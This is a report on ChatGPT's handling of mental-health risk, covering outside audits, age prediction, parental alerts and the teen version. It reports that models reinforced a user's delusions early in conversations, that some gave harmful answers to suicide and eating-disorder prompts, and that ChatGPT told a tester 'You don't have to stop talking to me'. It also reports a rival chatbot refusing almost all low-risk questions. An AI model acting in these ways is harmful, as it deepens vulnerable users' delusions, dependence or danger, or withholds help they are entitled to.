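Several of these tests suggest that the newer models respond better once a crisis is obvious. With no history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's delusions as metaphor or philosophy. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of GPT-4o and GPT-5, a rater noted that GPT-5 mostly reinforced the delusion in the first few turns of one conversation and offered more help later.

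*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 2,160 invented scenarios based on 18 real cases. Each scenario followed a crisis, such as psychosis, depression or addiction, through its clinical stages. GPT-5's answers improved the situation 76.4% of the time at the first stage and 93.0% at the fourth. Its weakest category was addiction, at 71.6%. That category includes dependence on a chatbot, which overlaps with emotional reliance, where OpenAI reported its largest improvement.

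GPT-5 also wrote the users' messages in this study, and the related GPT-5-mini graded the answers, so the overall scores may be too generous. This affects the comparison between stages less, because the same model graded both. The weakness at the first stage matters because the families' lawsuits describe months of conversation, and a model that responds only to an obvious crisis may respond too late.

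### Outside tests of questions about suicide

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, tested GPT-5.3 from 9 to 11 March 2026. They asked 30 questions 100 times each in the ChatGPT web app and 100 times through the API, the connection that lets developers use the model in their own products. Clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. Adding up the results for each question gives these rates of direct answers:

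| Risk of a direct answer | ChatGPT app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (6 questions) | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| High (5) | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| Medium (10) | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Low or very low (9) | 100% | 100% |

A direct answer is often the right one. The low-risk questions include how to help a suicidal friend, and refusing to answer that could do harm. When the researchers sent a test message that disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, the app answered directly 95% of the time, counting referrals to a crisis line as direct answers. The dangerous answers are those that help someone choose or carry out a suicide method.

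Across all five companies' chatbots, Cantor and colleagues found the apps more cautious than the APIs. On the very-high-risk questions, however, ChatGPT's app was less cautious than its API, mainly because of one question about firearm injuries. The app answered that question directly 25 times in 100, and the API did so once. The study doesn't explain this difference. It also tested only single questions, so it provides little evidence of how ChatGPT behaves after a long conversation.

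*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared successive OpenAI models through the API and found no steady improvement. On one set of suicide and self-harm prompts, GPT-5 gave potentially harmful answers 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. On eating disorders, which OpenAI's three categories do not cover, the rates were 18%, 58% and 54%. All three models scored close to 100% on two other safety tests, so the results depend heavily on which test is used.

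Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental health chatbot that had a harmful-answer rate of only 0.4% on the same suicide and self-harm prompts. But Ash also directly answered only about 5% of the lowest-risk questions in the set that Cantor and colleagues also used, such as which state has the highest suicide rate. Slingshot's commercial interest is a reason to doubt Ash's lead over its competitors. There is less reason to doubt the differences between OpenAI's own models, since Slingshot gains little from making GPT-5.1 look worse than GPT-5.

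### Safety summaries and Trusted Contact

Even a model that follows a whole conversation can miss a risk that is spread across several. A user might mention suicidal thoughts one day and ask an innocent-looking question about a medicine in a new chat the next. In May 2026 OpenAI described how it addresses this with safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier warning signs written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It can then refuse to give dangerous details, try to calm the situation or direct the user to help.

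OpenAI tested this on difficult simulated cases. Across separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. Related training for long single conversations raised safe responses by 50% when the risk was suicide or self-harm, but by only 16% when the user might hurt someone else.

OpenAI gave no starting rates and did not say whether these increases are relative or in percentage points. Because a safe-response rate cannot exceed 100%, the old rate was at most 67% if the 50% gain is relative, and at most 50% if it is in percentage points. Before the change, the model therefore failed at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm tests. OpenAI chose hard cases, so this is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

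The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. The work so far covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and not delusions, which can also build up over many separate chats.

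In 2026, OpenAI also added Trusted Contact, which can alert someone chosen by the user to a serious self-harm concern. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, a user can nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects such a concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send an alert.

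The alert gives the general reason but no chat details or transcripts, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT*. OpenAI aims to complete each human review in under an hour. The review should reduce false alarms, but an hour can be too long in an emergency. Users also have to set up the feature in advance, and those who turn to ChatGPT because they feel alone may have nobody to nominate.

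## Identifying teenagers and involving parents

Trusted Contact works only for people who choose to set it up. For users under 18, OpenAI decided on stricter rules that apply whether or not the user wants them. In September 2025, Altman (2025) explained in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that privacy, freedom and the protection of teenagers can conflict, and that OpenAI puts safety first for teenagers. For adults, it leans towards privacy and freedom. The company's internal phrase is "Treat our adult users like adults", which means giving them as much freedom as possible without causing harm.

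In Altman's hardest example, an adult who wants help with a story in which a character dies by suicide should get it, but a teenager should not. He also promised that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

These rules depend on knowing who is under 18. ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, but users state their own age when they sign up and OpenAI does not routinely check it.

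### How age prediction works

OpenAI announced its solution the same day, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025). The rollout began on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The current rules, in OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, work like this:

1. Software examines signals from the account, such as how long it has existed, the times of day when someone uses it, patterns of use and the general topics of conversation. The age the user gave also counts, but does not settle the matter.
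2. The software estimates whether the user is under 18. OpenAI's policy is to apply the under-18 version when it is unsure or has too little information.
3. If a new estimate moves an adult account into the teenage version, the account stays active. The user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.
4. An adult can then verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

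Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but never the selfie or ID. Around the time of the rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described Persona as returning only a yes or no. If that was accurate, OpenAI now learns more about the people who verify than it did then.

### Two kinds of error

Age prediction can mistake a teenager for an adult, or the reverse. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. The Journal put the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week, so that error rate would leave about 12 million without the teenage protections.

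OpenAI could identify more minors by requiring less evidence before it treats someone as a minor, but it would then misclassify more adults. The example below uses the Journal's figures and assumes 800 million adult users, roughly the number left after subtracting minors from the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February 2026. The error rates for adults and the lower error rate for minors are invented.

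| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minors treated as adults | 12% (12 million) | 5% (5 million) |
| Adults treated as minors | 5% (40 million) | 15% (120 million) |
| Share of people in the teenage version who are minors | 69% | 44% |

In this example the stricter threshold protects seven million more teenagers and restricts 80 million more adults, about 11 adults for each extra teenager. That might still be a reasonable trade, since an adult can correct the mistake with a selfie and a teenager may not know about it. But it would mean asking tens of millions of people for a selfie or an identity document.

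OpenAI does not appear to have published either error rate by early December 2026. Before the rollout, Vaishnavi J (2025), a former head of youth policy at Meta, asked in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* how accurate such a system must be when the person it misclassifies is 13. She also warned that predicting age from behaviour comes close to surveillance, and pointed to methods that reveal less, such as estimating age on the user's own device.

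Complaints are a poor substitute for error rates because they come mostly from adults, and a teenager who gets the adult version has little reason to complain. TechRadar reported that the system had placed more than a few adult subscribers in the teenage version, and quoted a Reddit user who threatened to cancel if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

The best outside evidence about teenagers whom ChatGPT fails to identify comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote as young adolescents. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, in which they discussed middle school and puberty and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its answers, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version.

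A week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns of use over time. But OpenAI has promised to choose the safer version when it has too little information, and that promise seems clearly to cover a new account whose user claims to be 13.

### The dispute over adult mode

Mistaking a teenager for an adult would be more harmful if adults could use ChatGPT for erotica. In October 2025, Altman announced a plan to allow this, hours after OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, the members unanimously objected, The Decoder reported, citing the Journal. They argued that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

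OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. Some of its employees worried about compulsive use and the loss of real relationships. The company was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes that involved children or lacked consent.

In early March OpenAI indefinitely postponed the launch, which it had planned for the first quarter. It said it wanted to focus on other products and that internal concerns and technical difficulties had contributed, so it is unclear how much the council's objection mattered. OpenAI said adult mode would still come, but as of September it had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and the existing limits on erotic content remained.

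### Parental controls and the path of an alert

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, almost four months before age prediction. According to *Introducing parental controls* (2025), either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation to link their accounts, and the other accepts. The teenager can end the link at any time, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent.

Parents can set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off voice mode, memory and image generation. They can also opt the teenager's conversations out of model training, which is on by default. Linking the accounts turns on a sensitive-content filter that only the parent can turn off. Parents cannot read the teenager's conversations.

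Parents can, however, receive an alert. As with Trusted Contact, automated monitoring looks for signs of self-harm and trained reviewers examine what it finds. If reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI said at the launch that it was still working out when to call emergency services, for example if a life was in immediate danger and it could not reach a parent.

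If a teenager's account isn't linked to a parent's, OpenAI has no parent to alert, however certain its reviewers are. Altman's promise to contact parents covered every user under 18, but OpenAI can keep it only for those with linked accounts. Age prediction doesn't close this gap, because estimating a user's age doesn't provide a parent's contact details.

OpenAI has since widened the alerts. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to a note added to *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian edition of its announcement. OpenAI said these alerts were not meant for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. In August it announced alerts about eating disorders. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that these went live on 10 September, more than three weeks later.

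### Do the alerts arrive?

The institute created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's. Its testers then played four teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the danger was explicit from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert, either within OpenAI's target of one hour or later.

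After reviewing a draft of the findings, OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and then added this to its help pages. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it did not say how many of each. The delay may explain some of the missing alerts, but not those on the accounts that had been linked for longer. It also means that parents would not have known that alerts did not work in the first few hours after they set up the controls.

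The accounts that the institute tested for weeks did produce alerts, but only four. Before the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 990 prompts from one account, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged in advance to call for crisis resources. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other after three days. A second account, tested after the launch, produced two alerts from 450 prompts, both within an hour of testing on the topic. The three-day delay is more worrying than the small number of alerts, because a parent may need only one warning rather than one for each crisis-level prompt.

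The institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of troubling conversations than on the severity of any one conversation. Four alerts are weak evidence for this, and OpenAI has not published its criteria. But if the conclusion is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a suicide plan for the first time without triggering an alert.

Even a reliable system would help only the families who use it. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky of the institute wrote that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of linked accounts, the usual delay or the rate of missed alerts. They added that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because parents don't understand them or don't use them.

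### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI has responded to low uptake by building protections into the teenage version itself. In December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2, it added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). The principles are based on four commitments: put teenagers' safety first, encourage support from real people, treat teenagers as teenagers, and be open about how the models should behave. OpenAI has also published a Teen Safety Blueprint, which calls for similar protections across the industry.

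ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes it as a set of defaults, rather than a separate app, for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or is predicted to be under 18. The defaults limit content about self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sex, remind users to take breaks, and steer homework requests towards step-by-step tutoring. Under the revised principles, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

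Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had published its first test scores against standards for teenage users, in the system card *GPT-5.6* (2026). A score of 1 would mean every answer met the standard.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
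| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |

These cases are again deliberately difficult and don't represent ordinary use. Eating disorders are the weakest category, with both new models failing on about one case in five. OpenAI also reported no statistically significant differences from the older models, which is odd because the eating-disorder score rose by 17 points. In a simple comparison of two equal samples, a gap that wide would be statistically insignificant only if each sample had about 50 cases or fewer. Either the tests were small or the statement was wrong, and OpenAI did not publish the number of cases. It included under-18 sections again in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September and in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) in October.

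The Youth AI Safety Institute reached a much harsher verdict on 7 October. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests showed that the protections worked. Its testers had sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it. These results cover the 201 mental health prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis response:

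| Share of answers that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any professional or medical resource, including a hotline | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The hotline figure fell most sharply for depression, from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%. Almost every crisis answer before the launch also contained a question, such as whether the user was hurt or in danger at that moment, but only 13% did afterwards.

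The new teenage settings may not be the cause, because OpenAI also replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, during the first round of testing. The institute acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of the new models from those of the new settings.

OpenAI's self-harm score of 0.987 and the institute's findings can both be right. OpenAI's test measures whether an answer breaks OpenAI's rules, and the institute agreed that ChatGPT generally refused to give self-harm methods or help with extreme dieting. The clinicians who reviewed the answers found much of the content sound. The institute's main complaint is that a harmless answer can still fail to connect a teenager with help.

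The institute found almost no change in friend-like behaviour. In one set of tests, ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual roleplay but still named a favourite colour and described what it enjoyed. Naming a colour is a minor breach of the principles. When a tester said their friends were worried about how much the tester talked to the chatbot, it replied, both before and after the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me". That reply is much closer to what OpenAI defines as encouraging emotional reliance.

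The institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some AI products. This is a reason for care when comparing its ratings of rival companies, but it matters less for a count of hotline referrals. Common Sense Media advised OpenAI on the parental controls, and in 2025 its senior director for AI programs, Robbie Torney, called them a good starting point. A year later, however, he told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents would wrongly expect the new version to warn them of trouble, stop acting like a friend and stop doing their child's homework.

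### Burden, privacy and delay

Critics object that OpenAI has passed responsibility to parents, who must learn about the controls, persuade a teenager to link accounts and then act on an alert that doesn't give the time of the conversation. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, that the aim was to make the chatbot safe "even if you don't use parental controls". That is the right aim, but it makes the quality of ChatGPT's answers more important, and the institute found fewer hotline referrals in those answers.

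Alerts also reduce teenagers' privacy, and for some that could be dangerous. One of the institute's fictional teenagers lives with an abusive father and says that contacting him would put her at risk. OpenAI says it shares only what a parent or emergency responder needs to know. It accepts that some alerts will be false alarms, and argues that warning a parent is better than staying silent. This argument is convincing when the parent is likely to help, but weaker when the parent is contributing to the harm. OpenAI has not explained how its reviewers handle such cases.

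The protections also came late. Parental controls arrived when ChatGPT had been public for almost three years, and five months after Adam Raine's death. OpenAI has described age prediction as hard to get right, which may explain why it took until 2026, but not why quiet hours and linked accounts, which require no prediction, took so long. Vaishnavi J wrote that lawsuits and bad publicity had forced OpenAI to act, though she credited it with unusual candour about the trade-offs. OpenAI was still adding restrictions around the start of November 2026, when it tightened the limits on teenagers' questions about firearms, even those that appear harmless (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*).
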